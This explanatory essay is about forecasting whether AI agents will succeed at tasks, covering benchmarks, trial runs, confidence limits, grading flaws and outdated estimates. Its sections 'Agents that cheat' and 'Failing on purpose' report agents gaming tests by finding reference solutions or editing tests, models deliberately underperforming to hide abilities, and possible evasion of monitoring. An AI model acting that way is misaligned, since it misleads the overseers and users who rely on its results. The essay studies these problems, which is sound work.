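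Krsteski and Meyer used results for 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks to test a forecast that assigns every task its benchmark's average difficulty. The forecast had an AUC of 0.81, but it can't show which of two tasks from the same benchmark is harder.

Their own forecasts contain some of that information. Within benchmarks, the rank correlation between predicted and measured difficulty was 0.40 when the model had seen other tasks from the benchmark and 0.23 when it hadn't. If difficulties follow a bell curve, the forecasts would identify the harder of two tasks about 64% of the time in the first case and 58% in the second. That is modestly better than a coin flip, but it may be worth 12 cents to someone sorting a long backlog.

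Benchmarks are better for choosing an agent than for predicting its success rate. Ndzomga tried to recover agents' full scores from a subset of tasks. With the best selection method, the subset explained 90% of the variation in scores when similar agents were in the data, but only 65% when the scaffold was new. The rank correlation stayed at 0.90 or above, so a new scaffold can shift all the scores while leaving the better agents ahead.

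### How many runs a forecast replaces

Ge and colleagues compared a forecast of an agent's ability with actual runs, using an adaptive test, which chooses each task based on the results so far. They held out 30 combinations of model and scaffold on SWE-bench Verified and set each one's starting ability estimate to the sum of the model's ability and the scaffold's, both estimated from other agents. The test then picked the task whose predicted success rate p was closest to 50%, because a result's information about ability is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%. After each result, it updated the ability estimate and used it to choose the next task.

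Before any runs, the starting estimate was off by 0.79 on average, enough to change the forecast for a task with a true success rate of 50% to 31% or 69%. A test that started with almost no information and chose tasks at random took about 10 tasks to become equally accurate. After about 40 tasks, the better starting estimate no longer gave an advantage.

The starting estimate reduces testing by about ten tasks. At $1.50 per task, that saves about $15, which hardly justifies building a forecasting model for one agent. If PaperBench testing could also be cut by ten tasks, the saving would be $4,750.

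Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, found a similar pattern for 107 agents. They predicted each agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from a few tasks, without using results from agents built on the same family of models. The errors below are in percentage points:

| Method | No runs | 1 task | 5 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the other agents | 13.9 | | | |
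| The agent's own score on random tasks | | 44.2 | 17.5 | 8.2 |
| Ability model using both | | 12.7 | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| Ability model, tasks chosen adaptively | | 8.0 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| Ability model and run logs, random tasks | | 8.1 | 6.3 | 4.3 |

The average result of other agents, which requires no trial runs, predicts more accurately than five runs but less accurately than 20. Since sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, the average is about as accurate here as seven or eight runs. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it is about as accurate as five. An ability model that uses both kinds of evidence predicts better than either kind alone.

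For the last row, a language model summarised each run's log under six headings written for that task, and a regression compared the summaries with those of other agents. After one run, this cut the error from 12.7 points to 8.1. Logs record how the agent worked as well as whether it passed, so reading them is one of the least compute-intensive ways to learn more from a trial run.

Ability models need enough earlier agents to predict well. *cua-speedrun* tested one with only eight reference agents and 32 tasks, and the model's predictions were off by 8.1 points on average. Averaging the agent's results on 32 random tasks, spread across levels of difficulty, was off by 5.1 points.

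All these experiments estimate the agent's overall ability. A prediction also depends on how difficult the new task is, which runs on other tasks can't determine.

### One run of the new task

A trial run of the new task is the most direct evidence of whether an agent can solve it, but a single run may succeed or fail by chance. *Bank-World* (2026) had four models attempt 25 banking tasks eight times each, in two settings. Of the 200 combinations of model, task and setting, 23 succeeded every time, 51 never succeeded, and 126 succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

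Mixed results seem to be much less common on METR's software tasks. GPT-5 had mixed results on about a third of the tasks that take people around two hours. The number of trial runs needed therefore depends on the kind of work. If an agent almost always succeeds or almost always fails at a task, one or two runs are enough to tell which.

Trial runs don't always have to finish. Shi and colleagues trained a program to stop a run once its outcome was predictable, for example because the agent kept repeating an edit that produced the same error. On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped about 35% of runs, with 95% accuracy, and saved about a third of the input tokens. But the program was trained on other agents' runs on the same tasks, so these figures don't apply to tasks that no agent has tried.

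### Adding trial runs to a forecast

The simplest way to combine the two is to treat the forecast as if it came from earlier runs. If a forecast of p is worth m runs, and the agent then succeeds in s of n trials,

updated probability = (m × p + s) / (m + n)

If a 40% forecast is given the same weight as ten trial runs, it counts as four successes and six failures. Three successes in three actual trials then raise the estimate to (4 + 3)/(10 + 3), or 54%. Statistically, the forecast is a beta distribution, and the formula gives its mean after the trials.

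The result depends heavily on how much the forecast is worth:

| A 40% forecast worth | After 3 successes in 3 | After 0 successes in 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 runs | 100% | 0% |
| 2 runs | 76% | 16% |
| 10 runs | 54% | 31% |
| 100 runs | 42% | 39% |

*Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) recommends treating a forecast as worth two runs for a related decision, whether to start a step before its inputs are ready. If the forecast were worth zero runs, one unlucky failure would rule out the step for good, while it would take about a hundred runs to change the estimate much if the forecast were worth 100. Someone with no forecast can use a uniform prior, one of the options in *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which is equivalent to a 50% forecast worth two runs.

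A forecaster with past results can calculate the worth instead of choosing it. Take all the tasks that received a forecast of p, and let v be the variance of their true success rates. Then

m = p(1 − p)/v − 1

If every task with a 40% forecast really has a 40% success rate, v is zero and no number of trial runs should change the forecast. METR's two-hour tasks are nearly the opposite. If GPT-5 always solves a third of them, never solves another third and solves each of the rest half the time, v is 1/6. A 50% forecast based on how long the tasks take humans then counts for only half as much as a single trial run.

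Forecasts based on task features can be better, but they are probably worth fewer than ten trial runs. To be worth ten, a forecast near 40% needs difficulty estimates that are typically off by only about 0.7 units. If they are typically off by 2 units, the forecast is worth less than two runs. The ability estimate in the adaptive test was as good as ten runs, but those runs were on other tasks and did not reduce the uncertainty about the new task's difficulty.

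Combining a forecast with trial runs can also make the estimate worse. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026) points out that a prior reduces random error but pulls the estimate towards the forecast, so the raw success rate can be more accurate if the forecast is wrong and the true rate is near 0% or 100%. For example, if a 40% forecast is given the weight of ten runs, an agent that always succeeds would have an estimated success rate of only 70% after ten successes in ten runs.

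### Short trials for a long job

Trial runs with a smaller budget than the real job can be misleading. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, gave four models 57 olympiad-level mathematics problems and used the models' success in attempts of 200,000 output tokens to predict their success in attempts up to eight times as long.

A simple forecast treats a run K times as long as a short attempt as if it were K separate short attempts. If each short attempt succeeds with probability q, the predicted chance of success is 1 − (1 − q)^K. This worked well for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. For Claude Opus 4.8, the predicted number of successes in 171 runs was typically off by about 7, because Opus often needed more than one block of 200,000 tokens to turn a good idea into a complete proof.

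Hasan and colleagues gave the models a correct idea in at most 25 words and recorded how long they took to finish the proof. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of finding the idea in each block. Once it has the idea, it has a 50% chance of completing the proof in the same block and a 100% chance by the end of the next. The model succeeds in one block 15% of the time, so the simple formula, which treats blocks as independent, gives 28% for two blocks. The correct figure is 30% (idea in the first block) plus 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 (idea and proof both in the second), or about 41%. With this correction, the typical error for Opus fell from 7.2 runs to 2.9.

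The same calculation shows whether to continue an unfinished run or start again. In the example, continuing solves the task in another 25.5% of all runs, whereas restarting the unsolved runs would solve it in only about 13% (0.85 × 0.15). For a new job, nobody has a correct idea to give the model, so the forecaster should let at least one or two trial runs use the full budget.

### Ten failures in ten

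People also use trial runs to argue that an agent *can't* do something, such as carry out a cyberattack. A few failures are weak evidence for this. If an agent fails n times out of n, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 26% for ten failures. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) derives this standard limit and stresses that an observed rate of zero is an estimate, not a proof. An agent with a 26% success rate fails ten times in a row about 5% of the time. Someone who gave the same agent ten more attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

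The 95% upper confidence limit on an agent's success rate falls below 5% after 59 straight failures and below 1% after 299. At $1.50 per run, 299 runs cost about $450, but at the top price in *InferenceBench* they would cost about $41,000.

Developers don't always publish the numbers needed for this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined reports of zero or near-zero results. An OpenAI report covered repeated runs of a single task, Anthropic counted tasks on which the model had up to 30 attempts, and tasks in a Gemini report had 5 to 30 attempts each. Five failures on a task leave an upper limit of 45% for that task, while 30 leave 9.5%. If a developer reports 0% without the number of attempts, readers can't calculate a limit.

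The limit also applies only to the budget and scaffold in the test. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a failure may only mean that the agent ran out of budget. Their measure of reach requires success in at least two of five runs, to exclude lucky solutions. That makes it too strict to support claims that an agent can't do a task, especially a dangerous one, where a single lucky success can be enough to cause harm. An agent with a 10% chance of success per run would meet the standard only 8% of the time.

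For long tasks, evaluators often set up a separate starting point for each milestone and test the agent from there. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what can be concluded when the agent fails every test. Suppose it fails ten times at each of four milestones, and we want 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the results support that conclusion for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support it for only up to 10 attempts.

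The gap is so large because the failures are compatible with a success rate of about 9% at every milestone. At that rate, an agent that has to start over after a failure needs four successes in a row, which has a chance of about 0.006% each time it starts. An agent that keeps its progress needs any four successes, and the chance of that in 11 attempts is above 1%. Both results assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the test, which the test can't check.

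### Moving the database

Suppose the owner of the web application now wants the agent to move it to a new database, and a successful move is worth $90. The agent's ability is 1.6, measured in runs capped at 2 million tokens, so the owner uses the same cap. At $3 per million tokens, an attempt costs up to $6, and reviewing the result takes $10 of the owner's time. An attempt is therefore worth making if its chance of success is above 16/90, or about 18%.

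The owner estimates a difficulty of 2.3 from the job's features. If that estimate were exact, the chance of success would be 33%. Past estimates were typically off by about 2 units, and averaging over that uncertainty raises the forecast to about 40%. The same uncertainty makes the forecast only about as informative as two trial runs.

Before the first attempt, the owner has a model check the instructions and tests for mistakes. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) puts the average price at about 60 cents per benchmark task, much less than a wasted attempt costs.

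For a single job, a trial run is simply an attempt, because the owner keeps the result if it is good. Each failure lowers the chance that the next attempt will succeed:

| Failures so far | Chance for the next attempt | Expected value | Maximum cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | $36 | $16 | Attempt |
| 1 | 27% | $24 | $16 | Attempt |
| 2 | 20% | $18 | $16 | Attempt |
| 3 | 16% | $14.40 | $16 | Stop |

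This plan succeeds about 65% of the time. It costs about $33 on average and comes out about $26 ahead.

With no forecast, the owner would assume a 50% chance of success, give that assumption as much weight as two runs, and stop after four failures instead of three, so the forecast makes little difference to this job. Trusting a forecast too much can be far more expensive. If the owner gave the 40% forecast as much weight as ten runs, the same rule would allow 13 failures and cost up to $208. Starting from a benchmark score of 93% with the same weight, it would allow 43 failures and cost up to $688.

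Now suppose the first two attempts lose some of the data, and the third reaches the 2-million-token cap while still making progress. A fourth attempt isn't worth the cost. But the third run's outcome is still unknown, so the owner can also consider raising its cap to 6 million tokens. That would cost up to $12 for tokens and $10 for the review, which is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 24%.

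The owner can't estimate that chance from the three attempts alone, because none of them went past 2 million tokens. In the owner's records of similar jobs, 18 of 30 runs that were unfinished at 2 million tokens succeeded by 6 million. The owner gives this 60% the weight of two runs and counts the two bad attempts as failures, which makes 1.2 successes in 4 runs, or 30%. Continuing the third run has an expected value of $27 and costs at most $22, so the owner lets it continue and will move the database by hand if it fails.

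## Grading errors, changed agents and unfamiliar tasks

The owner's last decision about the database relied on records of 30 similar runs. Such records are a good guide only if the runs graded as successes produced usable results, the agent hasn't changed since, and the new job resembles the old ones. A trial run of the current agent on the actual job meets the last two conditions, but it doesn't help if the grader is wrong.

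### Fixes that pass the tests but nobody would merge

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automatic tests with a reviewer's judgment on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests, which it couldn't see, in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged whether they could be added to the projects' official code without substantial extra work. None could, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong.

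METR estimated that repairing a passing submission would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the whole task takes. An agent that passed had therefore done most of the work but hadn't finished it.

Four passing submissions are too few to estimate a rate. In a larger follow-up, METR (2026) had four maintainers review 296 changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that their projects had already merged. They did not know which changes were human-written, and they accepted only 68% of those. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the agents' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their benchmark score, and that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

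A forecast fitted to test results therefore needs another factor:

P(usable) = P(passes the tests) × P(usable, given that it passes)

If the login bug has a 69% chance of a passing fix and half of passing fixes are usable, the chance of a usable fix is about 35%. The owner of a small web application may be less strict than the maintainers of a mature project, and can also ask the agent for changes, which the agents in METR's study couldn't make. The owner can get a better estimate of the share of passing fixes that are usable by reviewing some of them. Twenty reviews would estimate that share to within about 22 percentage points.

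The owner should repeat the reviews from time to time. METR found that acceptance rates were rising about 10 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores. But this evidence is weak, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

### Flawed benchmarks

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a valid benchmark. An agent should be able to solve a task only if it has the skill being tested, and the grader should accept a result only if the agent has solved the task. Of the ten benchmarks the paper examines, seven violate the first condition and seven violate the second.

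In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as a request to change a ticket that can't be changed. The grader accepts any run on these tasks that leaves the records untouched, so an agent that does nothing scores 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. Scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, were too low because websites had changed since its release. The changes broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section and lowered one agent's score there by 28 points.

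According to Zhu and colleagues, such flaws can distort measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms. That figure is a maximum, not a typical error in published scores. In SWE-Lancer, for example, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything, but this doesn't show that any agent did so. An error of 31 points in KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, is better evidence that flaws distort actual scores, because it was found by rechecking code that an AI system had already written.

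Flawed tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and software engineers identified 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests require details missing from the task description, and others accept incomplete solutions.

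Frontier models nevertheless passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, through weak tests, lucky guesses or access to the expected solution. Broken tasks may also help explain why McFadyen and colleagues found that extra tokens hardly raised scores on this benchmark, since using more tokens doesn't help an agent pass a test that rejects correct work.

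Zhu and colleagues warn that when an agent fails easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and that an agent that solves only hard tasks may have found a shortcut. The owner of the login bug can also run the two password tests on the unrepaired application, since any test that passes there doesn't detect the bug.

As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues propose a checklist for people who build benchmarks. They tried it on CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack web applications. Its grader had counted one kind of attack as successful whenever a certain command appeared in the database log, even if the command hadn't run. Fixing such flaws removed an overestimate of 33 points. That is a large improvement, but it comes from a single case study by the same people who wrote the checklist.

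### Agents that cheat

Some agents find these loopholes themselves. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. They used language models to check each run for evidence that the agent had deliberately got around the task in a way that affected its grade. One common method was to find the reference solution in the project's version history.

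On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with confirmed cheating rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Small differences between models mean little because the test settings varied and a task counted as cheated if even one pass was dishonest.

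Cheating can make a forecast almost meaningless. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffold, and calculated its time horizon in three ways. With GPT-5's slope, they give these forecasts for a task that takes a person 24 hours:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | Forecast for a 24-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 35% |
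| Leave out | 71 hours | 71% |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | over 88% |

METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It usually counts cheating as failure, which suits someone whose task has no hidden answer for the agent to find. But this assumes that the agent would have failed if it had worked honestly, and the audit by Luo and colleagues suggests that this assumption is often too harsh. Fable 5.1 passed 24 of the 36 tasks on which Fable 5 cheated, at most four of them by cheating. Fable 5.1 is a newer model, so Fable 5 might not have solved all 24 honestly, but it could probably have solved some.

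A forecaster can look for cheating by reading the runs that passed, especially those in which the agent searched old versions of the code, downloaded a solution or edited the tests. The owner of the login bug should run an unedited copy of the password tests after the agent finishes.

Luo and colleagues also repaired tasks by blocking the route an agent had used, replaying the exploit, and letting agents try again. The last step matters because one repair stopped the recorded exploit but left the same information available by another route. After the final repairs, no agent reached the protected information, and the judges accepted every new pass as legitimate. These results are encouraging but cover only three repairs on two benchmarks. The judges' accuracy is also uncertain. They matched the verdict in all 31 runs on which two human reviewers agreed, but the reviewers disagreed on eight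 others, which were presumably harder to judge.

### How quickly a forecast expires

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Extrapolating the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

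By early March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, more than double the estimate for Opus 4.5, which was released two and a half months earlier. Opus 4.6 had also solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once. Cotra now guessed that the estimate would be more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

That correction may have been too large. METR's usual scoring gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours in June. The time horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra in November was a working week, or about 40 hours, measured on a new set of tasks. The January median was too low, but 40 hours is at the edge of Cotra's original range and far below 100 hours.

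Forecasts for individual tasks go out of date for the same reason. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's early-2026 update, estimates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. OpenAI's models fit the faster rate. Their horizon rose from METR's estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 to 11.3 hours by the following June, a growth rate of about elevenfold a year.

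Suppose a forecaster has an old estimate that gives the best agent a 50% chance on some task. With GPT-5's slope, the correct forecast for the best agent *today* would be:

| Age of the estimate | Threefold growth a year | Tenfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 56% | 62% |
| 6 months | 61% | 72% |
| 12 months | 71% | 87% |

An estimate doesn't go out of date this way if the user keeps the same model and scaffold. But someone who always switches to the newest agent should probably replace ability estimates every few months.

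Success rates on a single benchmark can change even faster. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, though cheating may account for some of the rise. A forecaster who still gave each task a 23.3% chance would have a Brier score of 0.48, almost twice as bad as the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time.

Difficulty estimates should last longer than ability estimates, because a general improvement in agents raises their ability without changing the differences in difficulty between tasks. They become outdated when agents improve more on some kinds of task than others, for example if a developer trains a new model mainly on database work. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly this happens. Corrections to the tasks can change estimates too. When METR replaced its task suite and testing software in January 2026, it dropped or rewrote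 some tasks that were confusing or easy to cheat on, and the estimated horizons of all 14 models it re-tested changed somewhat.

A new scaffold can greatly change an agent's performance even if the model stays the same. eWeek (2026), a technology news site, describes a business agent that beat its underlying model by 11 points on spreadsheet tasks and about 15 points on GAIA. Most of the gain came from the scaffold, routing work between models, and specialist models. These results come from one author's paper about one system. A 15-point increase from 50% to 65% is equivalent to about four months of tenfold growth. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports a significant scaffold upgrade in February 2026, so a forecaster who compares scores from before and after that date isn't comparing models alone.

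The clearest sign of an outdated estimate is a run of results that would be unlikely if the forecasts were right. If 20 jobs each had a 50% forecast, 15 or more successes would happen by luck only 2% of the time. But this check is not very sensitive. If the agent's ability had risen by one unit, its true success rate would be 73%, and it would still succeed on 15 or more of the 20 jobs only about half the time.

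It's therefore better to retest the agent on a fixed set of tasks after every change. Results from Ge and colleagues' adaptive test suggest that 10 to 40 well-chosen tasks are enough, but they tried it on one benchmark, with models and scaffolds that already appeared in the data. Waiting for published estimates can take too long, since METR typically needs at least one to two weeks per evaluation. METR also skips some models. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a time-horizon estimate included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

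### Tasks unlike those in the data

An up-to-date ability estimate can still mislead if developers have trained the agent on work that resembles the benchmark. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that only 14 of METR's tasks were between one and four hours long, the range that the best models' time horizons passed through in 2025. The task descriptions are public, and many of the tasks involve cybersecurity contests or training machine-learning models. A developer that trains its model on those two subjects could raise the model's horizon, even unintentionally.

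If the horizon depended on those 14 tasks alone, one more success near the 50% point would raise it by about 40%. METR fits its curve to all the tasks, so the actual effect is smaller.

The critique gives an example in which the choice of tasks probably made an agent look less capable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but none of those lasting two to four. There were only six of the longer tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and the critique suggests that Anthropic was probably cautious about training cybersecurity skills. If so, the agent's failure on those tasks was a poor predictor of whether it could complete three hours of ordinary web development.

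The critique doesn't accuse developers of training for METR's test. METR staff disputed some of its statistical points, and one of them showed that the exponential trend also appears with a different curve. But a co-author of METR's original paper agreed that the limited number and range of tasks are among the main reasons people overrate or misinterpret time horizons.

Horizons can also differ greatly between kinds of software work. When Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of 12 hours, Cotra thought that agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified projects, such as writing a C compiler. With GPT-5's slope, a task forecast at 50% using a 12-hour horizon would be forecast at 85% using a 100-hour one. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 for software tasks that are easy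 to check and need few new ideas, but only hours or days at 90% reliability. Both are judgments rather than measurements, but both support giving a job with a precise specification and a good automatic test a higher forecast than its length suggests.

For very long jobs, the time one person needs may be the wrong measure. Cotra notes that a month of work usually splits into parts that several people can do at once, while an hour of debugging doesn't. A colleague of Cotra's proposed measuring how long a large team would need instead. A project that takes one person a year but a team two weeks would then count as a two-week task. No one has yet shown that this measure predicts agents' success better, though it sounds sensible.

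A forecaster should suspect that a new task doesn't match the records when it is longer than any task in them, or when its main skill barely appears there. Disagreement between forecasting methods is another warning. If the agent's time horizon implies an 80% chance of success and a forecast from task features gives 30%, at least one method is probably relying on a pattern that doesn't apply to this task.

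Hiding a whole category of work when testing a method, as Ge and colleagues did with entire benchmarks, is a well-supported way to measure how much accuracy the method loses on unfamiliar tasks. To reduce that loss, they recommend collecting some results on the new kind of task and refitting the difficulty estimates.

### Problems that nobody knows how to solve

Some tasks have no similar solved tasks to learn from. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it with several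 proof-checkers the next day.

The grader was therefore about as reliable as a grader can be, but the advance forecasts were far off. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that one week before the proof, forecasters still put its date at 2035. If that was their median and the chance of a proof was constant over time, they gave it about a 7% chance of arriving within a year and a 0.15% chance of arriving within a week.

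One surprise can't show that these forecasters were badly calibrated, since events with a 7% chance do happen. But they had recently seen strong evidence of rapid progress. Häggström (2026) points out in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the proof was a huge surprise even though OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts solving open problems on 6 October.

None of the methods could have given a good forecast here. No person had ever finished the task, so it had no human completion time. Earlier agents' failures would have shown only that the problem was too hard for them, not by how much. The search-time formula t/P needs the probability of generating a correct proof, which nobody could estimate without knowing what one looked like. Outsiders also couldn't have tested the agent, because Alpöge used an unreleased model.

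A forecaster could start from the success rate on comparable open problems, but would need to know how many were tried as well as how many were solved. The 722 manuscripts would imply a success rate of 80% if OpenAI had tried 900 problems and less than 4% if it had tried 20,000. The rate would also go out of date with the next model. For such tasks, it's safer to set a budget that the user can accept losing than to rely on a precise probability. A task probably belongs in this group if experts can't name an approach they expect to work.

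### Failing on purpose

An agent could also deliberately perform below its ability, for example because a low score on a dangerous task would make its developer more willing to release it. In experiments, language models have hidden abilities when instructed or trained to, and occasionally when only given a reason to. Nobody knows how common this is outside experiments, and there is little reason to suspect it when an agent fails at an ordinary task such as fixing a login bug.

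An agent that deliberately fails only in tests must be able to recognise them. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. This isn't evidence that the model failed on purpose, and its cheating would have made its scores too high rather than too low.

Deliberate failure would matter most for claims that an agent can't do something. The 26% upper limit on an agent's success rate after ten straight failures holds only if the agent was trying to succeed. An agent can also fail at a task it could otherwise solve because its budget is too low, but a forecaster can rule that out by raising the budget.

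One warning sign is that an agent fails easy tasks but solves harder ones of the same kind, although broken tasks can produce the same pattern. Another is that its score drops when the prompt describes the consequences of a high score. Researchers have also proposed training the model briefly on correct solutions. If its score rises more than such brief training could explain, the model probably had the ability already. This test has worked on models that researchers had trained to hide an ability, which is weak evidence that it would work on an agent that resists the training.

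METR warns that if future models show much less misbehaviour, they may have learned to evade monitoring. It adds that ordinary testing before release can't settle whether they have, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.
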